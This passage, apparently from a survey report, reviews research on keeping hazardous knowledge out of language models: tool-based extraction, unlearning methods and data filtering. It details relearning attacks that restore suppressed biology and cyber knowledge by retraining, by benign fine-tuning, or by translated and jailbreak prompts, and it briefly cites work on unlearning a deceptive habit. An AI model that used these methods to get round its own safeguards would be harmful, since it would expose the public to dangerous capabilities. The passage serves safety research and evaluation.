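The defences helped only partly. An instruction to refuse extraction attempts lowered the recovered share of the medical collection from 82% to 58%, and a keyword filter lowered it only to 77%. Each question resembles a normal one, so checking questions separately reveals little sign of extraction.

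ToolSiphon recovered only records that the user had permission to read. If a shop's order tool returns only the orders of the customer who is logged in, that customer can't use it to see anyone else's orders, however many questions they ask. But many tools have no such limits. Zang and colleagues found that 56.2% of 4,626 tools in three collections had no permissions of their own. For material that every customer may search, such as repair manuals, a developer can cap how many different records one account can retrieve in a day, though someone with several accounts can still collect more.

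## Unlearning and what relearning recovers

Checking that a model has lost knowledge is harder than checking that an agent has lost a tool. Unlearning trains a model until it does badly on the forget set but still does well on the retain set. A bad score on the forget set doesn't show whether the training removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. Researchers test this by trying to bring the knowledge back with more training.

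### Three unlearning methods

Ordinary training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts its training text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, the loss for that word is −log p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The simplest way to unlearn a text is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to increase the loss on it. Gradient difference does this for the forget set while training normally on the retain set. It minimizes

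L = −L_forget + α × L_retain,

where L_forget and L_retain are the average losses on the two sets, and α sets how much the retain set counts. With α at zero, only gradient ascent is left.

The minus sign causes trouble because the loss, −log p, grows without limit as p approaches zero. The algorithm can therefore keep damaging the model long after the unwanted answers have stopped. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) tested both methods on a small Llama model that had to forget 400 of 4,000 facts about invented authors. After gradient ascent, the model scored zero on the knowledge it should have kept. It scored 0.435 after gradient difference, compared with 0.591 for a model trained without the 400 facts.

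Ren and colleagues point to another cause of the damage. When gradient ascent trains a model to forget an invented author's birth year, it also makes the model worse at predicting phrases like "was born in", which the model needs for many other sentences. A popular variant, negative preference optimization (NPO), limits the damage by making smaller updates as the unwanted text becomes less likely.

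Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. Each layer of a language model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, which the next layer uses. RMU picks one layer and a random list u, then trains the model to minimize

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here h(x_f) is the layer's output for a forget text, h(x_r) is its output for a retain text, and h₀(x_r) is its output for the same retain text before unlearning. The bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers, and c sets the size of the random target. The first term pushes the output for every forget text towards this one meaningless target, so the later layers get no useful information from it. The second term keeps the outputs for ordinary text close to what they were before unlearning.

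Circuit breaking also scrambles internal activity, but it has no fixed target. It trains the model so that a harmful text produces a pattern at right angles to the one it produced before, while harmless texts keep their old patterns. For example, if each pattern were only two numbers and a harmful text used to produce (3, 4), the new pattern could be (4, −3), because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The aim is to leave nothing of the original pattern that later layers could read with a simple weighted sum. *Deep Ignorance* applied circuit breaking at six layers of its models.

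They did so with adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay frozen. Ren and colleagues note that a method that freezes the original weights cannot erase what they hold. Anyone who receives the adapter as a separate file can switch it off, so a developer has to merge it into the original weights before publishing the model.

### The usual test and its flaws

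Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each biology question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The biology questions cover harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, such as which viral vectors can carry genes into non-dividing cells. Researchers take a low score as a sign that the model lacks the more dangerous knowledge too.

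The biology part has a serious flaw because some of its questions can be answered without knowing any biology. In the tests for *Deep Ignorance*, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a similar figure, 42%, and adds that options such as "All of the above" are usually right. A small Google model answered 172 of the questions correctly in every possible order of the options, and it could answer 39 of those without seeing the question.

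Some WMDP questions can be answered from the options alone, so a model that has lost all its biology knowledge could still score 46%, which would look like failed unlearning. Retraining a model on WMDP questions could also teach it to answer this way, which would look like recovered knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* therefore excludes every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. It also adds a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

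WMDP also contains near-duplicates. Two of its questions are about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, so training on one reveals the answer to the other. Even without this overlap, a WMDP score measures only factual knowledge, and making a weapon also takes practical skill.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

In many earlier relearning tests, researchers retrained a model on part of the forget set and measured how quickly its score recovered. This made it hard to tell whether the retraining uncovered hidden facts or taught them again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in 2024 by retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others, and other researchers have since adopted their test.

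They used three collections of facts that Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, had learned in pretraining. One contained the years of twentieth-century events, and another came from MMLU, a broad exam covering subjects from law to physics. The third consisted of the 785 WMDP questions that remained after they removed near-duplicates, questions that test skills, and the chemistry part. For each collection, the experiment had four steps:

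1. Divide the facts into five groups of 157, with as little overlap in content as possible.
2. Unlearn all five groups, using the facts written as plain sentences.
3. Retrain the model on four of the groups, now written as multiple-choice questions. These 628 facts are called T.
4. Test the model on the remaining 157 facts, called V.

Gradient difference and RMU greatly lowered the model's scores, while a third method, training on wrong answers, lowered them less. After all three methods, retraining on T restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on V. These results are for unlearning that reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the event years.

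They also attacked two models that other researchers had prepared. The first, the RMU model published by the method's inventors, regained most of its lost accuracy. The second used RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. It resisted some training settings, but a wider search found others that worked as well on it as on the unprotected model.

The answers in V can't have come from T. Learning that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. But retraining on T can undo whatever was stopping the model from answering, and because the unlearning treated both groups alike, the answers in V come back too.

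Retraining might also raise scores by making the model better at multiple-choice tests. Deeb and Roger controlled for this by also retraining the original model on T and using its score as the baseline. Picking the longest answer could explain some of the recovery on WMDP, but not on the questions about event years, where every option is a four-digit number.

### Calculating the recovery rate

The 88% is a recovery rate, which Deeb and Roger define as

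accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after retraining.

Suppose the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one scores 63%. The recovery rate is 63 ÷ 70, or 90%. But random guessing scores 25%, so perfect unlearning would produce a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 70, or 36%, instead of zero. Subtracting 25 from both scores corrects for this and gives a rate of (63 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25), or 84%.

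| Unlearned model's score on V | Recovery rate | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 90% | 84% |
| 40% | 57% | 33% |
| 25% | 36% | 0% |

The correction makes little difference to the main result. If the original model scored 70%, an 88% recovery rate becomes 81%, and if it scored 50%, the rate becomes 76%. The correction matters much more for low rates, which can look like partial recovery when there has been almost none.

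### Facts that a model learned late

Deeb and Roger ran the same test on a fourth collection, the randomly chosen birth years of invented people. These weren't in any model's pretraining data, so they first fine-tuned the model on them. RMU again hid the facts without removing them. But after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the model scored nearly 100% before unlearning, it scored at most about 35% after retraining. A model never trained on any of the birth years reached 31.2% after the same training on T, so retraining recovered very little of the unlearned information.

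The attack may have failed to recover birthdays that were still in the model. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which the birthdays had to be present. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half. Retraining on T raised its score from 35% to 83%, so the attack can recover hidden birthdays.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easy to reverse. This affects how to interpret much of the research, because two common benchmarks test unlearning on material that researchers teach the model shortly beforehand. TOFU uses facts about invented authors, and MUSE uses books and news articles. A method that does well on either may still fail on virology that a model learned over months of pretraining. The birthday result is also sensitive to the dataset.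 Retraining did recover the facts in an earlier version, where some names appeared twice with different birthdays, but no longer did so after Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates.

### Recovery through unrelated training

An attacker may not need any of the forgotten material to recover what a model has unlearned. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on ordinary web pages. RMU had lowered a Llama model's score on the biology part of WMDP from 71.0% to 10.8%, and the fine-tuning raised it to 72.0%. LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, had lowered the score to 3.0%, and it rose to 72.7%. The training took about 20 minutes on one chip. On a second biology test, a tenth of that training was usually enough.

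The very low scores were already a reason to doubt that unlearning had removed the models' knowledge. A model that knew no biology would get about 25% by guessing. These models scored lower because they often gave no usable answer, which Doshi and Stickland counted as wrong. The LLMU model answered only a few of the WMDP biology questions, but it got 59% of those right.

Some of the web pages may have mentioned biology, but they can't have taught the model all of it in 20 minutes. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on general Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while a model that had never learned the material gained nothing from the same text.

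*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites experiments in which training on just ten unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities. In another experiment, altering the model's internal activity without changing its weights brought its WMDP biology score to 64.7%, slightly above the 64.4% it had before unlearning. The researchers who ran the experiments concluded that unlearning was about as robust as ordinary safety fine-tuning.

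A customer can therefore undo unlearning by accident. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters may end up with a model that answers questions about pathogens.

### What unlearning changes inside the model

By 2025, researchers had collected several kinds of evidence that unlearned models still contain the material they were meant to forget. Ren and colleagues review experiments in which shortening a question, or adding a computer-generated string of characters to it, brought back the missing answer. However, some attacks can succeed even if the model doesn't contain the material. One kind feeds the model specially optimized numbers in place of words, and these numbers can themselves carry the answer, so the model can produce facts it never learned.

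The review's best evidence comes from comparing a model's internal activity on different questions. Questions about an invented author the model was trained to forget form a separate cluster, whereas real forgetting should make them produce much the same activity as questions about an author it had never come across. Placing one of these questions next to an ordinary question also makes the model fail at the ordinary one. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forgotten material has become a signal for the model to behave as if it knew nothing. This conclusion applies even to gradient ascent, which they class among the methods intended to remove knowledge.

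Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the source of this behaviour in individual neurons. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activity by how much a small change in that activity would change the answer's probability. Real removal should weaken the neurons that favour the answer, but most methods mainly strengthened neurons that oppose it, which the researchers call spurious unlearning neurons. As a made-up example, suppose the favourable influences add up to 10. The methods leave them near 10 and add opposing influences of −12, for a total of −2. Further training that weakens the opposition to −3 raises the total to +7, and the answer returns.

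Yang and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion weights that had unlearned facts about celebrities and got all the test questions wrong. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised accuracy on the rest to 48% when the model had unlearned them through gradient difference, 53% through RMU and 68% through gradient ascent. Adding a penalty for strengthening the opposing neurons held accuracy to 15% after the same retraining. On a second model, accuracy still rose to 29% after retraining on three tenths of the facts.

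A second explanation is that retraining restores patterns shared by many texts. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured how a model's internal activity varies from one forget text to another. A few directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variation and reflect what the texts have in common. Many minor components hold details specific to each text. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and retraining on similar texts quickly restores them. Because all the forget texts share these components, retraining on the facts in T restores them and also helps the model answer questions about V.

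Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the recovered share of a change:

1 − e^(−k·σ²·n),

where σ² is how much the activity varies along a component, n is the number of retraining steps and k is a constant. Suppose one component varies 100 times as much as another. By the time retraining has undone 99% of the change to the first, it has undone only 4.5% of the change to the second. Unlearning that changes the minor components should therefore last longer.

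### The newest methods under attack

Xiao and colleagues used this idea to develop minor component unlearning (MCU), which is added to other unlearning methods. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's attack, using a newer Llama model of the same size. MCU worked best with MLP Breaking, a method related to circuit breaking that targets the parts of each layer thought to store facts, and with CIR, which filters the dominant components out of each update to the weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on V after unlearning and then after retraining on T.

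| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Event years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The full combination resists relearning much better than RMU. Its recovery rate was 4% on biology, 20% on cybersecurity and 14% on event years, compared with 64%, 91% and 91% for RMU. These rates are corrected for guessing and measured against the original model's score in the table. The combination also did much less damage, keeping the model's MMLU score within about a point of the original 65.1%, while RMU lowered it to between 45.5% and 56.8%. Deeb and Roger's finding that at least 88% comes back therefore no longer holds for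 the best methods under the same attack.

The low scores are also some evidence that the facts in T did not reveal those in V in the 2024 experiment. If they had, retraining should have raised these models' scores too, unless the new methods also made the models worse at learning.

However, a failed attack doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Xiao and colleagues' formula implies that a component that varies a hundredth as much takes 100 times as many steps to restore. They argue that an attacker couldn't reliably restore the minor components even with unlimited steps, but their argument uses a simplified model of training. An attack 100 times as long as Doshi and Stickland's would still take less than a day and a half on the same chip.

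Most comparisons use a small, fixed amount of retraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), for example, describes an attack with 50 documents and at most 500 steps, and warns that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. Such tests can rank methods, but they don't show how much effort an attacker would need.

The resistance can also end suddenly. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes an attempt to remove a deceptive habit rather than a body of facts. A hardened version of the model QwQ showed the habit in about 4% of test cases after an attack with ten examples, but in 83% to 86% after an attack with 25. Testing with only ten examples would have made QwQ look safe. A second model held up better, showing about half as much deception as a model without the hardening.

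Other recent methods have had more modest success. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) presents one called FRP and tests it on TOFU's invented authors, using a score that measures how much forgotten text an attacker can extract. After ten rounds of retraining, the score was 0.752 for FRP, 0.820 for NPO and 0.999 for RMU. The attacker's training data included forgotten material, so the retraining probably retaught some of the text. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a further training stage after unlearning. With this stage, the model recovered less of what it had unlearned after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. The stage also made the model better at learning a new task, so the resistance didn't come from making the model harder to train.

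### When users cannot retrain the model

Defenders of suppression argue that this matters only if someone can retrain the model, which most users of a closed model can't do. Ren and colleagues think that for many commercial products, the model only needs to avoid reproducing the material in the situations the developer expects.

The evidence on the older methods goes against this defence. Doshi and Stickland also attacked their models using only prompts, either translating the questions into other languages or putting five solved questions on an unrelated subject before them. Translation into Hindi raised the LLMU model's score on WMDP biology from 3.0% to 37.4%. Deeb and Roger cite a study in which people broke through RMU with handwritten prompts, although it had resisted many automated attacks.

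Some of the reported increases sound worse than they are. The largest, 1,750%, is a rise from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity questions translated into Farsi, which is still below the 25% that guessing would score. The score was this low because the model left many questions unanswered. When it did answer in Farsi, it was right 47% of the time, the same as the original model in English. The suppression evidently left the knowledge intact and only made the model less likely to answer.

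Newer methods support the defence better. BLADE, developed by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, trains a model to be uncertain about forgotten text and stops once it is uncertain enough. On TOFU, two standard jailbreak prompts extracted the forgotten answers in 2% to 3% of attempts, compared with 11% to 26% for RMU. A program that searched for the most effective string to add to each question succeeded in at most 2 of 25 cases. After attackers retrained the model on the forgotten answers, BLADE's overall score, which combines forgetting with the preservation of other knowledge, fell by an average of 69%. The retraining may have partly taught the model the answers again, so the drop is better evidence of how easily the answers can be recovered than of whether BLADE had hidden them.

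These results are for facts about invented authors, which the model learned late, and late-learned facts are the easiest to unlearn. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues haven't tested BLADE on a whole subject such as dangerous biology, which overlaps much more with what the model should keep. The string search also covered only 25 questions per test. Even where no attack succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 11%, by the same calculation as for Uppala's 200 tasks.

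Suppression does have one advantage, because it can hinder a model from using a document that somebody pastes in, while removal leaves that ability intact. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking made models worse at answering biology questions even when the prompt included the passage containing the answer. This protection failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

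Suppression can therefore be a reasonable extra layer for a closed model that nobody outside the company can train. It makes accidental disclosure less likely and some attacks harder. This reasoning no longer applies if the provider sells fine-tuning, because ordinary customer data may bring the knowledge back. Such a provider should repeat its safety tests on each customer's fine-tuned model, since the original results may not hold for it. Publishing the weights later would remove the protection altogether.

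## Models that never learned the material

Retraining restores unlearned knowledge easily because most of it stays in the weights. Data filtering avoids this by removing the material from the text before training. An attacker then has to teach the model the knowledge, which should take much more data than restoring unlearned knowledge. To find out how much more, researchers have trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text and then attacked both.

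### A filter for dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, describes a filter that researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford built to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. By then, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had published precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filter worked.

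Modern training sets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, so nobody can read them all, and running a large model over every one would be expensive. The team therefore combined a cheap test with a more careful one:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents that the makers of WMDP had collected as a biology forget set. A program then searched the training data for these terms and passed every document that contained fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed.
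2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted material. Documents above a threshold were out.

The second test can prevent a news story from being removed just because it mentions pathogens twice. Running this test took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering job took a day and a half on 80 chips.

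The filter's best-known figure, 8.42% of pretraining documents removed, comes from discarding everything the keyword blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. The team tried the classifier only on the data for the final stage of training, a smaller collection with more specialised text. There, it would have kept nearly half of the documents the keywords flagged, lowering the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

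Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) chose to remove too much rather than too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* puts the filter's recall at 98% and its precision at 44%, meaning that it caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were something else.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered and unfiltered data. Each model's training used 550 billion tokens, which for the filtered models meant repeating a little of the remaining text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They did no better than chance on WMDP questions that didn't present the answer options side by side.

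On ordinary multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking lowered the scores slightly more than filtering did. Someone who only questioned the models would have had little reason to prefer filtering, which requires a new pretraining run. Filtering's advantage appeared when the researchers retrained the models.

### Ten thousand steps of hostile training

*Deep Ignorance* attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the 24,453 biology documents, going through them twice. This took roughly 10,000 steps and covered about 305 million tokens. Each step adjusted the weights once, based on 16 passages. Each model was attacked four times, twice by changing all of its weights and twice by training a small adapter.

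The filtered models resisted the attack better than any of the others throughout its 10,000 steps. Earlier attacks had needed several hundred steps at most to undo safeguards added after pretraining, so the paper describes the improvement as more than tenfold. Training on harmless Wikipedia text with the same settings as this attack undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked most of the knowledge.

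One attack, which altered the filtered models' internal activity while they answered, worked surprisingly well. It raised their scores on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without visible options. The researchers suspect that it only made the models better at guessing on multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the models more resistant to this attack.

The researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, which is not much training. One run took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. At that rate, an attack ten times as long would cost about $1,000. The researchers agree that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands.

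Good training data is probably harder to get than computing time. The documents and questions for the WMDP benchmark cost more than $200,000, even though they were fairly harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. This difficulty would stop many individuals, but a government laboratory may already have the documents and the people who understand them. Nobody has yet worked out how much an attack's success depends on the effort put into collecting its training data.

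The experiment also gave the filter an advantage it would lack in practice. Its keywords came from the same 24,453 documents that the attack used, and WMDP's questions cover the same subjects, so the filter targeted exactly what the researchers later tested. A developer who wants to prevent real weapons work has to guess which documents matter.

The team also tried teaching the model false facts, in addition to leaving true ones out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the 24,453 documents to include errors, producing a subtle version and a crude one, and the researchers mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of training. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The false text may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to pick up on clues in the questions.

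### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English web pages that quoted occasional French phrases. A developer using a document filter to remove those phrases would have had to discard a lot of English too.

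Rathi and Radford therefore filter single tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because their models, of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show any dangerous abilities. The two subjects are close enough to make this a fair test of precision.

Rathi and Radford first found examples of medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical features. Its neighbours also counted if they activated at least one, so that the label would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then used these examples to train a much smaller classifier, which labelled the full training set. The classifier uses the words before and after a token, because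 a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program.

They handled the labelled tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model reads the medical words, but the training algorithm ignores how well it predicts them. Removal also replaces each medical word with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. From the sentence "She parked the car and inserted the catheter", the model would read only that she parked the car and did something hidden by the markers.

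For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did. With either kind of filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Models trained on token-filtered text also gave poor free-form answers to health questions, including one that began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering had little effect on the quality of their answers to general requests, but it slightly lowered their biology scores.

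### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

For their largest models, Rathi and Radford report a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 for token removal, compared with about 30 for document filtering. A slowdown of 7,000 means that, by their estimate, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the filtered one with a seven-thousandth of the training computation.

The slowdown grew as the models got bigger, which sounds as if bigger filtered models know less medicine. In fact they know more. A simplified version of the mathematics shows how both can be true. Suppose a model's loss on medical text depends on the amount of training computation, C, as follows:

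unfiltered: L = a × C^(−b)

filtered: L = a × C^(−d)

Here d is smaller than b, because a filtered model improves more slowly. An unfiltered model matches the filtered one when it has used C^(d/b) units of computation, so the slowdown is

C ÷ C^(d/b) = C^(1 − d/b).

If d is half of b, the slowdown is the square root of C:

| Computation used on the filtered model | Unfiltered model that is equally good at medicine | Slowdown |
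|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | 100 units | 100 |
| 1,000,000 units | 1,000 units | 1,000 |

The larger filtered model is further behind an unfiltered model of its own size, but it is better at medicine than the smaller filtered one. If the ability became dangerous at the level an unfiltered model reaches with 1,000 units of compute, a filtered model would reach that level with a million. Filtering therefore greatly increases the compute needed to reach a dangerous level, but a developer who keeps building bigger models may eventually get there without meaning to.

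Token filtering clearly beat document filtering, but the true slowdown could be a good deal higher or lower than 7,000-fold. The largest model in the experiment used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the smallest. A model with a seven-thousandth of the largest one's computation would be much smaller than any of them, so the figure appears to rest on extending the trend well below the smallest model.

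An attacker also avoids this penalty, because it applies to training on filtered text, and the attacker can use medical text. Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical articles until they matched the unfiltered model. This took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning with RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. These advantages are much smaller than 7,000 or even 30. As the models grew, the retraining needed also shrank as a share of the original training for every method, fastest for RMU.

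The 1.5-fold advantage for document filtering is also well below the tenfold improvement in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods. One measured recovery by exam scores and the other by how well the model predicted medical articles. A model can get better at predicting articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, so that measure may recover sooner than exam scores. Filtering was more durable than unlearning in both experiments, but developers cannot rely on either multiple.

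### When the filter misses something

No filter catches everything, and even a few more errors can matter a lot. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, the first few added errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors mattered less once there were already many.

One remedy for material the filter misses is to lower the classifier's threshold. This also removes more harmless text, but a big enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. Rathi and Radford found that lowering the threshold works even with a poor classifier, though the resulting models were somewhat worse at everything.

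Shilov and colleagues take a different approach with selective gradient masking, which they published in December 2025. They leave the unwanted material in the training data but try to confine it to one small part of the model, which they delete at the end. In an experiment that removed biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia, they reserved a few dozen of the 4,096 processing units in one part of each layer, along with one of the 32 components that relate words to each other. Each article then trained the model according to its label:

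| Article | Parts of the model in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved part | Ordinary weights only |
| No label | All | All |

Only a tenth of the harmless articles needed a label. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

The benefit comes from the unlabelled articles. Once the reserved part of the model has learned some biology from labelled articles, the model mostly uses that part to process unlabelled biology articles too. These articles therefore mainly change the reserved weights, even though training doesn't restrict their updates to those weights. The researchers confirmed this by measuring how strongly each kind of text changed each part of the model.

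Another experiment measured how much still escapes when trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In this experiment, 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. After the part of the model reserved for Spanish was deleted, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. So about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas with a filter, all the Spanish it misses goes into ordinary training. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

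In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For the same general ability, gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. But when the researchers retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text, it lasted no longer than the strict filter:

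| Method | Steps to regain the lost biology | Biology tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the Wikipedia data, or about 137 million tokens. Recovery from gradient masking took about two-thirds of that amount of biology text, while recovery from RMU took about a tenth. The gradient masking figure is close to what we would expect if the model had to relearn the subject.

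Gradient masking slowed general learning by about 5% to 6%. For a leading model, that slowdown could cost millions of dollars, so a developer with an accurate filter may not want to pay for it. The method is most useful where labels are poor. The evidence for it comes from models with at most 254 million weights.

Another option is to make an existing model unlearn the material, then train a new model from scratch to copy its predictions, a method called distillation. If the existing model has unlearned biology, its predictions contain little of it, and any biology still hidden in its weights should not pass to the new model. According to Rathi and Radford, Lee and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained this way can match one trained only on harmless data.

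Distillation should also reduce the damage from mislabelled text. If the filter misses a virology page, an ordinary model learns to predict the page's actual words, but a distilled model learns only what the older model would have predicted. The protection depends on how well the unlearning worked, since any virology that the older model still reveals can pass to the new one. The developer also has to train a second model. *Deep Ignorance* describes the tests by Lee and colleagues as covering models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps, compared with 10,000 steps in its own attack.

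Researchers don't yet know whether missed material will matter more or less for the largest models. Shilov and colleagues cite experiments in which the number of malicious documents needed to corrupt a model stayed about the same as models grew, which suggests that larger models need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better on larger models, even with an imperfect classifier. Attackers design malicious documents to have as much effect as possible, so Rathi and Radford's result is closer to what happens with ordinary documents that a filter misses by accident. But their largest model was small, and they warn that much more capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that remain after filtering.

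### Can a model refuse what it never learned?

A model that never learned a subject still needs to refuse some questions about it. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models suggested that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A user might believe such an answer, so a refusal would be better. But critics of filtering worry that a model must be trained on a subject to recognise which questions to refuse.

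Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, and then asking new questions of both kinds. The results depended on how they had filtered the data:

- With token removal, the models refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and they refused hardly any more of the other questions.
- With loss masking, they refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.
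- With document filtering, they refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

So models could still refuse when they hadn't learned the material, but document filtering, the simpler and more common method, made refusals much less precise. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy after token removal because the model only has to distinguish words it learned from words it didn't.

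If that explanation is right and a model distinguishes only between familiar and unfamiliar words, it should represent all medical topics in much the same way. Rathi and Radford tried to tell neurology from infectious disease using the models' internal activity, and they were less accurate with the filtered models than with the unfiltered one. A developer who filters out two subjects may therefore struggle to make the model refuse questions about one and answer usefully about the other. But a model that knows neither subject has little useful to say about either, which makes this less of a problem.

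### Facts and habits

Filtering works less well against unwanted behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two research groups that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of their training data. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. In *Deep Ignorance*'s own tests of one group's models, filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

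*Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is because knowledge is precise. A model can't work out the details of a laboratory method without reading something about it, and only a small share of documents covers the subject. Insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests requires no particular facts. A model that has never read an insult still knows the words to write one, and a few examples in a prompt may be enough to make it do so. Reading about bad behaviour may also help a model recognise and avoid it.

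If this is right, data filtering works much better for a broad, specialised subject such as virology than for a narrow habit. For example, it would do little to stop the shop's support agent from making false promises of refunds. The agent needs to understand refunds to do its job, and a false promise uses the same words as a true one.

Filtering out a subject also takes it away from people who need it for good reasons. Rathi and Radford tried to remove all of medicine, and Shilov and colleagues tried to remove all of biology. Either kind of model would be useless to a vaccine researcher. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* targeted only text related to biological weapons and left general abilities almost unchanged, but that text includes dual-use virology that a vaccine researcher may need. One solution is to keep a second version of the model, with the subject included, for people the developer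 trusts. With gradient masking, a single training run produces both versions, since the developer can save the model before deleting the reserved part.

With ordinary filtering, a developer can teach the missing subject to a copy of the finished model. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so teaching the copy should cost much less than training again from scratch. They expect it to remain expensive for an attacker, but if the developer can afford it, so can another company or a government that has downloaded the weights.

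### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many, according to *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, Moonshot AI's public download page for the model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced the model in October 2026 and said it had removed material about hacking from the training data.

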